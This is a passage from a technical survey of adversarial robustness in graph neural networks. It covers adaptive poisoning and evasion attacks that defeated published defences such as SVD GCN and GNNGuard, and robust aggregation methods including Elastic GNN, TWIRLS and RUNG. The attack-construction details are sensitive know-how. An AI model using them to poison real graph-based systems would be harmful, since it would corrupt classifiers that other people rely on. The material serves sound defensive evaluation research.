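| Soft Median with GDC | Takes a robust average over a denser graph |

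The list leaves out adversarial training, in which a model learns from graphs that have false edges added on purpose. That method needs a clean graph, which a defender against poisoning does not have. Training on variations of a poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack.

Many of the defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. They also retuned the GCN, which ended up with 64 hidden units instead of 16 and a much higher dropout rate. Comparing tuned defences with an untuned GCN would have exaggerated the defences' benefit.

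### Data and score

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer. Each of five random splits had 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The local tests used 120 target nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 links. Both the local and global tests covered evasion and poisoning.

At every budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks and kept the lowest resulting accuracy. They included attacks with smaller budgets and attacks computed against the other models. The recorded accuracy therefore cannot rise with the budget, whereas in the HANG experiments it rose as the attacker injected more nodes.

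The result for each model is a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget. The score for global attacks is the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP, $a_{\text{MLP}}$:

$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db .$$

RAUC stands for relative area under the curve, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to the MLP's. Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the area so that an MLP scores 0 and a model that is always right scores 1.

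A model that starts 15 points above the MLP and whose lead shrinks steadily to zero at a budget of 4% gets the same score as one that starts 10 points above and whose lead shrinks steadily to zero at 6%, because both areas are 30 before rescaling. A defence can therefore raise its score through higher clean accuracy as well as greater resistance to attack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Models with high clean accuracy also tended to have high robustness scores, though part of that relationship follows from how the score is defined.

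For local attacks, the metric is the plain area under the curve, which plots the share of targets still classified correctly instead of accuracy. It needs no cut-off because the attacks broke virtually every target within the maximum budget of 200% of the target's degree.

### Why poisoning is harder to test

In poisoning, every change to the graph leads to a different trained model, so an evaluator must either reuse edges from an evasion attack or differentiate through training. Reusing edges takes little compute, but the edges may exploit a peculiarity of one trained model. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried it on Pro-GNN, the edges worked only if the new model began training from the same random seed. They largely solved the problem by training several copies of the model from different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step.

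Differentiating through training is more laborious. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$, the parameters after $E$ steps are

$$\theta_E(A') = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{E} \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_{k-1}}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

The altered graph $A'$ appears in every term, and each $\theta_{k-1}$ also depends on it. The attacker has to trace an edge's effect through all these steps, which takes a lot of memory and often requires simplifying the training. For the GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues limited one such attack to 100 steps. If the simplified training differs too much from the real one, the attack will be weak and the defence will look more robust than it is.

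The details of the simplified training can matter a lot. Metattack usually became stronger when this training used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Metattack and Meta-PGD produced the strongest global poisoning attacks. For local poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues only reused edges from evasion attacks, so that test was less demanding.

### How the attacks got past the defences

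Some defences took almost no work to break. Against Jaccard GCN, the attacker only has to choose edges that the filter keeps, and a first working attack took about half an hour to develop.

SVD GCN took three days. Its low-rank approximation keeps only the 50 strongest components of the adjacency matrix, which filters out most edges that Nettack adds. The gradients through this step are unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each new edge would survive. If $P$ is the projection onto the components that the approximation keeps, the estimate for an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

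$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ii} + P_{jj}\right).$$

The attack multiplies each candidate change by this weight, so it favours edges that will pass the filter. Connecting to nodes with many edges was especially effective. The average node degree in the attacks on SVD GCN was about 20, compared with 2 in the global attacks on the GCN.

An attacker who differentiates through GNNGuard's filter may get a gradient of zero for the edges the filter removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues changed the calculation so that the filter no longer suppressed the gradient, and increased a constant that was so small it made the calculation numerically unstable. They used this modified defence only to search for edges to change, then tested those changes on the original. Similar gradient problems might explain why the white-box injection attacks that Song and colleagues ran in the evasion setting did no damage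 to GNNGuard.

Random-propagation GRAND is hard to poison because the randomness in its training makes the gradient noisy. The attack therefore used the same random seed in each iteration and one version of the features per round instead of several. Even so, Meta-PGD found strong changes only when it started from a poisoned graph that already worked against Pro-GNN.

The Soft Median depends on the distances between a node and its current neighbours, so it gives no gradient for edges that do not exist yet. To get these gradients, the attack computed distances to all other nodes. Geisler and colleagues had already run some adaptive attacks on the Soft Median, but the new attacks lowered its measured robustness further.

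### Robustness fell by about 40%

Across all the tests on Cora ML, scores under the adaptive attacks were on average 40% lower than under attacks computed on an untuned GCN, and the drop on Citeseer was similar. This is a relative drop in the score, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

The next table gives the scores for global attacks on Cora ML. "Transfer" means the attack targeted the tuned GCN, and "adaptive" means it targeted the model in that row.

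| Model | Poisoning, transfer | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, transfer | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 0.12 | – | 0.21 |
| Jaccard GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Random-propagation GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
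| Soft Median with GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Under the transfer attacks, all seven defences beat the GCN in both settings. The adaptive attacks removed most of this advantage. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that almost half of the defences do worse than the GCN under global attack and most of the others make little difference. Most defences also brought little or no improvement in the local tests.

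SVD GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% when the attacker changed 2.5% of the edges before training (poisoning), and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% after training (evasion). Random guessing among the seven classes would be right about 14% of the time. In the 2020 experiments of Geisler and colleagues, SVD GCN had defended against Metattack poisoning better than the Soft Medoid. That attack targeted a GCN, so its edge changes were not chosen to survive SVD GCN's low-rank approximation.

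SVD GCN's collapse also raises the average fall from transfer to adaptive attack. In the table, this average is about 44% for poisoning and 43% for evasion, but about 36% and 35% without SVD GCN.

Under poisoning, only SVD GCN was clearly worse than the GCN when the GCN is judged by the stronger of two attacks. The attack designed for the GCN lowered its score to 0.12, but the graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed to poison Pro-GNN lowered it to 0.10. If the score of 0.12 were used instead, five of the seven defences would rank below the GCN.

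### Random-propagation GRAND and the Soft Median

The Soft Median and random-propagation GRAND were the most successful of the seven defences, but their gains were smaller than their original papers had suggested. Under evasion, the Soft Median scored 0.29, the best result in the table, compared with 0.21 for the GCN. This lead of 0.08 is about 40% of its 0.19 lead under the transfer attack. GRAND's lead over the GCN fell from 0.15 to 0.02, a difference too small to mean much when scores are rounded to two decimal places.

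Under poisoning, random-propagation GRAND scored 0.13 and the Soft Median 0.12, against at most 0.10 for the GCN. Both defences may be less robust than these scores suggest, because the adaptive attacks may have missed their specific weaknesses. To two decimal places, those attacks did no more damage than graphs designed to poison Pro-GNN, which were also the starting point for Meta-PGD. Under evasion, by contrast, adaptive attacks lowered both scores by at least 0.10 more than any attack computed on another single model.

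Random-propagation GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML, under both poisoning and evasion. One possible reason is its shorter propagation on Citeseer, which gives a node's own features a larger guaranteed weight (1/3 versus 1/9 on Cora ML). Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warn that researchers have developed most defences using only these two datasets, and that robustness could be even worse on others.

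*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) compared models on graphs whose nodes carry text. The performance of both ordinary and robust GNNs depended heavily on the type of attack and on the text encoder, which turns the text into features.

The strongest attacks on both defences deleted more edges than those on the GCN. The shares below combine poisoning and evasion.

| Model | Deletions, global attacks | Deletions, local attacks |
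|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Random-propagation GRAND | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 1.6% | 17.3% |

The running example suggests why deletions work against a median. With honest neighbours at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, adding a false one at 9 moves the mean from 1.0 to 2.33, while deleting the one at 0.8 moves it only to 1.05. Either change moves the median from 1.0 to 1.05, so an attacker facing a median loses nothing by deleting an edge rather than adding one. Deletions also weaken random-propagation GRAND, which relies on redundant neighbours. Insertions still made up most of the changes against both defences.

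The local results may overstate the Soft Median's robustness, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test it against the local attack that was usually most effective. That attack is a brute-force search, which tries every possible edge change near the target, makes the most harmful one and repeats. They did not run it on the Soft Median because recomputing the denser GDC graph for each candidate change would have taken too long.

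### The perturbed graphs as a test for new defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their code and the altered graphs from their attacks. They propose these graphs as a "unit test", a quick check that a new defence should pass before anyone designs an attack against it. If even one of the graphs removes the defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, as SVD GCN shows. Under evasion, the attacks designed for other individual models never lowered its score on Cora ML below 0.25, so it would have looked better than the GCN. The adaptive attack designed for SVD GCN reduced the score to 0.02. For poisoning, the corresponding scores were 0.14 and 0.02.

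### Limits of the study

The full comparison covers only two small citation graphs, although Mujkanovic and colleagues also applied an adaptive attack to ogbn-arxiv. They considered only changes to edges and did not test diffusion GRAND or any other defence based on a differential equation.

The attacker in this test knows the model's parameters, the data and the defence, so a defence that fails here might still be useful in practice. Success is a more reliable guide, because a model that withstands this attacker should also withstand one with the same budget and less information.

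The scores, like all attack results, are only upper bounds on robustness, and some are probably looser than others. Researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, while one team had recently adapted the attacks used against each defence. The GCN's score is therefore probably closer to its true robustness, and better attacks could reduce the remaining lead of the Soft Median or random-propagation GRAND.

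### Later practice, and the case of RGDM

Researchers have adopted the standard unevenly. Hou and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test RUNG. The papers on HANG and fractional diffusion included white-box evasion attacks but used ready-made Metattack graphs for poisoning. Zhu and Lan tested ExpectileGCN in 2026 without any optimised attack.

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) partly follows the protocol. It trains a generative diffusion model to create extra labelled nodes, with edges to the existing ones, and adds them to the graph before training a classifier. Part of the generator learns to ignore suspicious edges. The false edges stay in the graph, but the classifier has more labelled examples and relatively clean connections to learn from.

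Wang and colleagues first tested RGDM in the usual way, by running Metattack on the original graph and then adding the new nodes. In their adaptive test, the attacker instead altered the enlarged graph, including edges to the new nodes, and the classifier then trained on the result. Both are poisoning tests, and in both the attacker could make edge changes equal to 25% of the number of edges in the original graph. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the existing defence SG-GSR alone and then for SG-GSR with RGDM.

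| Graph | Standard Metattack | Adaptive, enlarged graph | Adaptive, through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 → 79.1 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 74.5 → 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 → 75.3 | 69.5 → 73.4 | 69.2 → 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 → 88.8 | 84.7 → 87.6 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PubMed | 87.2 → 88.6 | 84.9 → 87.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |

RGDM's benefit is larger under the adaptive attacks than under the standard one on all four graphs. On Cora, it is 1.3 points under the standard attack and 3.0 and 2.4 points under the adaptive ones. An attack designed to defeat RGDM should normally reduce its benefit, so these attacks may not exploit its main weaknesses.

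The attacker knows the whole system, including the generator and the classifier, but makes limited use of this knowledge. In the last column, the attack follows gradients through the step that selects edges. Wang and colleagues do not show that the attack can differentiate through the random sampling that produces the new nodes. They also report only one type of attack at one budget, whereas the 2022 protocol takes the strongest of several attacks at each budget.

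The timing of the first adaptive attack is also a problem, because the attacker acts after the generator has produced its nodes. The generator therefore works from a graph without false edges. A real poisoning attacker would probably alter the graph earlier and try to corrupt the generator as well. The standard Metattack test covers that situation, but its attacker knows nothing about RGDM.

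## Elastic GNN and TWIRLS: ℓ1 smoothing and the bias it accumulates

In the 2022 test, the Soft Median kept the largest lead over the GCN under adaptive evasion attacks. Elastic GNN and TWIRLS, two defences from 2021 that the test did not include, derive a similar robust average from an optimisation problem. Each defines a quantity that good features should minimise, then uses the steps of a minimisation algorithm as the layers of a network.

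### Aggregation as denoising

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, showed that ordinary aggregation already fits this description. It treats a node's features as a noisy signal and looks for a cleaner one that varies little across edges:

$$\min_F\ \lVert F - S\rVert^2 + c\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\right\rVert^2 .$$

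$S$ holds the features before aggregation and $F$ the features after it, with one row $f_i$ per node. The first term keeps each node's features close to their initial values, the second penalises differences across edges, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

A GCN layer takes one step of gradient descent on this problem. At the starting point $F = S$ the first term is already at its minimum and has no effect on the step, so with a step size of $1/(2c)$ the result is $\hat A S$, the usual weighted average. APPNP takes many smaller steps, each of which mixes the starting features back in:

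$$F^{(k+1)} = \frac{1}{1+c}\,S + \frac{c}{1+c}\,\hat A F^{(k)} .$$

Because the penalty is squared, an edge pulls its two ends together with a force proportional to their difference. In the running example, with five honest neighbours around 1 and three false ones at 9, minimising $\sum_j (f - x_j)^2$ gives the mean, 4.0.

ℓ1 smoothing penalises the size of each difference instead of its square. Minimising $\sum_j |f - x_j|$ gives the median, because every neighbour now pulls equally hard whatever its distance, and the forces balance when there are as many neighbours above as below. Any value between 1.1 and 1.2 is a minimum here, and 1.15 is the usual choice. Moving the false neighbours from 9 to 900 would change nothing.

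### Elastic GNN

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, wanted features that are smooth within a cluster of similar nodes but can jump at its boundary. A false edge between two classes resembles such a boundary, so they expected the same property to help against attacks. Their objective combines both penalties:

$$\min_F\ \lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\right\rVert + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{\tilde d_j}}\right\rVert^2 + \frac12\lVert F - S\rVert^2 .$$

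The first norm can be the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, which treats each feature separately, or the Euclidean length of the difference vector, which treats the features together. $S$ is the output of an MLP that takes only the node features as input. The aggregation that follows has no trained weights.

Plain gradient descent does not suit the ℓ1 term, which has a kink wherever two neighbours agree. The solver therefore keeps a separate record $Z$, with one row per edge, of how hard the ℓ1 penalty is pulling the two ends together. Let $\Delta$ be the matrix that turns $F$ into the list of scaled differences across edges, and let $\mu = 1/(1+\lambda_2)$ and $\beta = 1/(2\mu)$. Each round has four steps:

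1. Average as APPNP does: $Y = \mu S + (1-\mu)\hat A F$.
2. Apply the pulls from the previous round to get a provisional result: $\bar F = Y - \mu\Delta^\top Z$.
3. Add $\beta\Delta\bar F$, the provisional differences, to the pulls. Then shorten any row of $Z$ that is longer than $\lambda_1$ to exactly that length. (This is the proximal update for the ℓ1 term.)
4. Apply the new pulls: $F = Y - \mu\Delta^\top Z$.

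With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 3$, $\beta$ is 2. A difference of 8 across a false edge would add 16 to the pull in one round, but the cap limits the pull to 3. A difference of 0.1 across a genuine edge adds 0.2 per round, and the pull can keep building until the difference disappears. On Cora, 37% of edges had almost no difference between their ends, compared with 2% under APPNP. Differences across edges between classes were on average 2.03 times those across edges within a class, compared with 1.57 times under APPNP.

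Liu and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to the minimum. With $\lambda_1 = 0$ the pulls vanish and the method is APPNP.

However, the squared term weakens the protection. Suppose the node in the running example has a starting value of 1, its neighbours are fixed, degrees are ignored and each active penalty has a weight of 3. The squared penalty alone gives 3.88 and the ℓ1 penalty alone gives 1.1. Together they give 3.64, because the squared term still lets a false neighbour pull harder the further away it is. The combination does better against three false neighbours at 2.5, where it gives 1.3 and the squared penalty alone gives 1.54.

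The robustness test used Metattack, a poisoning attack, to change up to 20% of the edges. The attack targeted a surrogate and not Elastic GNN itself. These are the accuracies in per cent at the 20% budget, using the length of the difference vector for the ℓ1 penalty:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.0 | 62.0 | 51.3 | 77.4 |
| GAT | 59.9 | 61.0 | 51.5 | 68.2 |
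| Squared penalty only | 67.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 85.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty only | 70.3 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 86.4 |
| Both penalties | 70.5 | 64.7 | 77.5 | 86.4 |

With only the squared penalty, the model is essentially APPNP, and it achieves 7.7 of the 10.5 points by which the full model beats the GCN on Cora, and 8.4 of the 9.0 on PubMed. Most of the gain on these two graphs therefore comes from the separate MLP and from mixing its output back in at every step. The ℓ1 penalty matters more on Polblogs, where it adds 12 points, and on Cora at a 15% budget, where it adds 5.

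On Citeseer it added nothing at 20%. All four variants with an ℓ1 term scored exactly 64.7% there, with the same spread between runs. This may be because tuning set both penalties to zero, which the search range allowed, and so reduced every variant to an MLP. Liu and colleagues did not test an MLP, but one that Hou and colleagues later trained on the same proportion of labels reached 67.7% on Citeseer, more than any model in the table did on that graph. Liu and colleagues also left out rival defences, saying they were studying smoothing and not proposing a defence.

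### TWIRLS and iteratively reweighted least squares

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms*, allow a wider family of penalties. Their model, TWIRLS, minimises

$$\lVert F - S\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho\left(\lVert f_i - f_j\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a function that rises ever more slowly, or stops rising, as the difference grows. With $\rho(z^2) = z^2$ this is the ordinary squared penalty, and with $\rho(z^2) = |z|$ it is ℓ1 smoothing.

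The solver, iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), replaces this problem by a series of easier ones with squared penalties. It alternates between two steps. The first gives every edge a weight equal to the slope of $\rho$ at the current difference,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\partial\rho(z^2)}{\partial z^2}\bigg|_{z = \lVert f_i - f_j\rVert},$$

which for the ℓ1 penalty is $1/(2\lVert f_i - f_j\rVert)$. The second step improves the features with those weights held fixed. At the step size used in the attack tests, it is a weighted mean of the node's starting features and its neighbours' current ones:

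$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i + \lambda\sum_j w_{ij} f_j}{1 + \lambda\sum_j w_{ij}} .$$

With a suitable constant added, the weighted squared penalty equals the true penalty at the current difference and lies above it everywhere else, so any step that lowers the squared version also lowers the true objective. In a GNN the weights act as attention, but they follow from the objective and need no training. The ℓ1 weight becomes infinite when the difference between two neighbours is zero, so Yang and colleagues cap it. Reweighting adds little training time. On ogbn-arxiv, a round of training took 0.81 seconds with it and 0.75 seconds without.

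In the running example, without the node's own value, the estimate starts at the mean, 4.0. The honest neighbours are then about 3 away and the false ones 5 away, so the false ones get somewhat smaller weights, and the weighted mean is 3.12. The next four rounds give 2.42, 1.92, 1.59 and 1.38. After seven rounds the estimate is 1.20, inside the range that minimises the sum of distances. A network that reweights its edges only once would stop at 3.12.

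In the attack tests, TWIRLS reweights only once, halfway through 32 rounds of propagation on Cora and 64 on Citeseer. It also uses a harsher penalty than ℓ1. Between a lower and an upper threshold, the weight falls with distance $z$ as $z^{-1.9}$, so a neighbour ten times as far away gets about an eightieth of the weight, compared with a tenth under ℓ1. Beyond the upper threshold the weight is zero, which removes the edge. *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a later paper on the same model, notes that such an objective may be non-convex, in which case descent can end in a local minimum.

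Yang and colleagues let Metattack change 20% of the edges before training (poisoning), with a GCN as the surrogate:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Jaccard GCN | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| SVD GCN | 66.5% | 65.3% |
| GNNGuard | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| TWIRLS without reweighting | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| TWIRLS | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Reweighting raised accuracy by about seven points on both graphs. Removing the upper threshold changed it by less than half a point, probably because the weights of distant neighbours were already tiny. These results support a penalty that nearly ignores large differences. They are weaker evidence about ℓ1 smoothing, which Yang and colleagues did not test under attack. As with Elastic GNN, the attack did not target the model itself, and the comparison did not include an MLP.

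### Three defences as one estimator

Hou and colleagues argue that the Soft Median, TWIRLS and Elastic GNN all approximate ℓ1 smoothing. Without its squared term, Elastic GNN has the same objective as TWIRLS with an ℓ1 penalty if differences between nodes are measured by their Euclidean length. If they are measured coordinate by coordinate instead, the best value for a node given its neighbours is the dimension-wise median, which the Soft Median approximates. The Soft Medoid corresponds to the version that uses Euclidean length.

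This would explain why the three had similar accuracy in Hou and colleagues' local evasion tests, despite their different architectures. The evidence for Elastic GNN is weaker than for the other two, because Hou and colleagues did not know how to attack it adaptively and instead used perturbed graphs from the 2022 study.

Two of their other experiments are consistent with the same explanation. When they transferred global evasion attacks between models on Cora, the most damaging attacks on ℓ1 models came from other ℓ1 models, which suggests that these models share weaknesses. They also built a pure ℓ1 model, which stayed within three points of the Soft Median on both Cora ML and Citeseer under PGD poisoning of 5% to 40% of the edges.

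The equivalence is only approximate, for several reasons:

- **Normalisation.** Elastic GNN divides a node's features by the square root of its degree before comparing them. The form of TWIRLS that Hou and colleagues analyse divides by $\sqrt{1+\lambda d_i}$, and the Soft Median compares the features as they are. The three can therefore disagree about which neighbours are outliers.
- **Soft weights.** A very distant neighbour has almost no pull on the Soft Median, whereas under ℓ1 it pulls as hard as a near one.
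- **Unfinished convergence.** Elastic GNN stops after ten rounds in its attack tests. TWIRLS was an exception to the pattern in the transfer experiment, which Hou and colleagues attribute to its single reweighting step: it does not always reach the minimum of the ℓ1 objective.
- **Other penalties.** Elastic GNN got its best poisoning results with the squared term included, and TWIRLS with its truncated penalty. Neither version is an ℓ1 model.

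### Estimation bias

An ℓ1 estimate limits each false neighbour's pull but never reduces it to zero. Hou and colleagues call the resulting error estimation bias, and argue that it accumulates as the attacker adds edges. The table shows the running example with one to five false neighbours at 9:

| False neighbours | Mean | Median (ℓ1) | Soft Median, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
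| 1 | 2.33 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.4 |

Each of the first four false neighbours moves the median by 0.05 in the same direction. With five, half the values are false, and the median is the midpoint between the two groups. The Soft Median hardly moves with fewer than five false neighbours, so it shows little of this bias. Its errors come mainly from false neighbours at moderate distances.

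Hou and colleagues trace the effect to a known property of ℓ1 penalties in statistics. When used to remove noise from a set of coefficients, such a penalty sets the small ones to zero but also reduces every large one by a constant $\lambda$, although the large ones are probably real. On a graph, the coefficients are the differences across edges. Suppose two nodes with starting values 1 and 9 share a false edge, and their new values $a$ and $b$ minimise $\frac12(a-1)^2 + \frac12(b-9)^2 + \lambda|a-b|$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they move to 1.1 and 8.9. If the first node has ten such edges, each to a different node at 9, it moves to 2.0. Honest neighbours would limit this movement, as they do in the table.

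To illustrate the same point in two dimensions, Hou and colleagues drew honest points from a normal distribution centred on (0, 0) and outliers from a tighter one centred on (8, 8). They then estimated the centre of the honest points when outliers made up 15%, 30% and 45% of the data. The ℓ1 estimate, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, was always closer to the truth than the mean but drifted further from it as the share of outliers grew. They plot the results without giving numbers, but the two distributions determine what to expect from a large sample:

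| Share of outliers | Error of the mean | Error of the ℓ1 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 45% | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The honest points have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so the ℓ1 error is small at 15% and serious at 45%. The median in one dimension is known to follow a similar pattern. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the error that outliers can cause grows roughly in proportion to their share $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is below a fifth. Above that, the bound grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/(1-2\varepsilon))}$, which tends to infinity as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

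The median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimate that shifts along with the data, a result Huber proved in 1964 and *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) recounts. Another such estimate can have less bias only in easier cases, such as when the outliers lie far from the honest data. In the simulations of *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), the median's bias stayed at about 0.32 in one contaminated setting however large the sample was, while the bias of Tukey's estimator, which ignores points beyond a threshold, shrank as the sample grew. But Tukey's estimator could have a large bias in small samples, where it sometimes failed to identify the outliers, and a node with five or ten neighbours provides only a very small sample.

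RUNG, Hou and colleagues' own model, also ignores neighbours beyond a threshold. In their two-dimensional simulation, this kind of estimate stayed close to the truth at all three shares of outliers. Once they were the majority, it settled on the outliers' centre instead.

Hou and colleagues also use accumulated bias to explain why ℓ1 models lose so much accuracy at large attack budgets. The running example suggests that bias only partly explains this loss under local attacks. Four false neighbours move the median by 0.2 in total, still within the honest range, and the fifth moves it by another 3.9. A local budget of 100% lets the attacker add as many false neighbours as there are honest ones, enough to reach the breakdown point. Bias is a better explanation at smaller budgets, particularly for nodes near a decision boundary and for nodes whose honest neighbours differ widely, where the median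 can move further within the honest range.

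## RUNG: ignoring edges between dissimilar nodes

RUNG (Robust Unbiased Aggregation), presented by Hou and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024, aims to avoid the bias of ℓ1 smoothing. Its penalty pulls connected nodes together less strongly as the distance between their features grows. Once that distance reaches a threshold, the edge has no effect on either node.

### The minimax concave penalty

RUNG looks for the features $F$ that minimise

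$$\mathcal H(F) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij}) + \lambda\sum_i \left\lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\rVert^2, \qquad y_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert .$$

Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is the output of an MLP that takes only the node's own features as input. The objective has the same form as in Elastic GNN and TWIRLS, but with a different penalty:

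$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma, \\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

This is the minimax concave penalty (MCP). For small differences, the term $y^2/2\gamma$ is negligible, so the MCP is almost the same as ℓ1. The penalty is constant for differences of $\gamma$ or more. With $\gamma = 3$, the penalty is 0.098 for a difference of 0.1, 0.83 for a difference of 1, and 1.5 for any difference of 3 or more.

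The slope of a penalty is the force with which an edge pulls its two ends together. For the MCP it is $1 - y/\gamma$ up to the threshold and zero after it:

| Difference across the edge | Squared penalty | ℓ1 penalty | MCP, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

*Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) introduced the MCP for regression with many candidate variables. The MCP levels off to avoid the bias of an ℓ1 penalty, but any penalty that levels off must be concave somewhere, and this can give the objective several local minima. Among all penalties that start with a slope of 1 and are flat from $\gamma$ onwards, the MCP has the smallest maximum concavity, $1/\gamma$, hence its name.

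*Vector-Valued Graph Trend Filtering with Non-Convex Penalties* (Varma, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the MCP to differences across the edges of a graph. Its goal was to remove random noise from signals that are smooth within regions but jump between them, and it did not consider attackers. Hou and colleagues judged that the existing algorithms for such problems needed too much computation for GNN layers and were hard to train through, so they developed their own.

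### The weight of an edge

Like TWIRLS, RUNG uses iteratively reweighted least squares, so the weight of an edge is the slope of the penalty with respect to the squared difference:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{d\rho_\gamma(y)}{d(y^2)}\bigg|_{y=y_{ij}} = \frac{\rho'_\gamma(y_{ij})}{2y_{ij}} = \frac12\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 3$, an edge's weight is 4.83 for a difference of 0.1, 0.33 for a difference of 1 and 0.08 for a difference of 2. The weight is zero for differences of 3 or more, so RUNG effectively prunes the edge.

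RUNG recomputes all edge weights in every layer from the current features, so an edge with zero weight in one layer can regain weight in the next if the features of its two nodes have moved closer together. Jaccard GCN filters edges only once, as does TWIRLS in its attack tests.

RUNG computes an edge's weight from features divided by the square root of each node's degree, so the weight depends on degree as well as dissimilarity. Suppose the target has the value 1 and eight links. If a false neighbour has the value 9 and four links, the scaled difference is $9/2 - 1/\sqrt 8$, or about 4.1, so with $\gamma = 3$ RUNG ignores it. If the same neighbour has 16 links, the difference is only about 1.9 and RUNG keeps the edge. False edges to well-connected nodes are therefore harder to prune, although the layer also gives such neighbours less influence.

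### From the objective to a layer

With the weights fixed, the quantity to minimise is

$$\hat{\mathcal H}(F) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E} w_{ij}\,y_{ij}^2 + \lambda\sum_i \left\lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)}\right\rVert^2 .$$

Its gradient with respect to the features of node $i$ is

$$\nabla_i = 2\left[(q_i + \lambda)f_i - \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}f_j - \lambda f_i^{(0)}\right], \qquad q_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{d_i},$$

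where the sums run over the neighbours of $i$, so $q_i$ is roughly the average weight of the node's edges.

Ordinary gradient descent would subtract $\eta\nabla_i$ from each node's features, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is guaranteed to work only if $\eta$ is at most $1/\lVert \operatorname{diag}(q) - W\odot\hat A + \lambda I\rVert$, where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and $\hat A$ is the GCN's averaging matrix. That limit depends on the graph and on the weights, which change in every layer. Too large a step size can make the features diverge, while a very small one requires many layers.

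Newton's method avoids the choice by using second derivatives, which describe how sharply the objective curves in each direction. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix

$$2\left(\operatorname{diag}(q) - W\odot\hat A + \lambda I\right).$$

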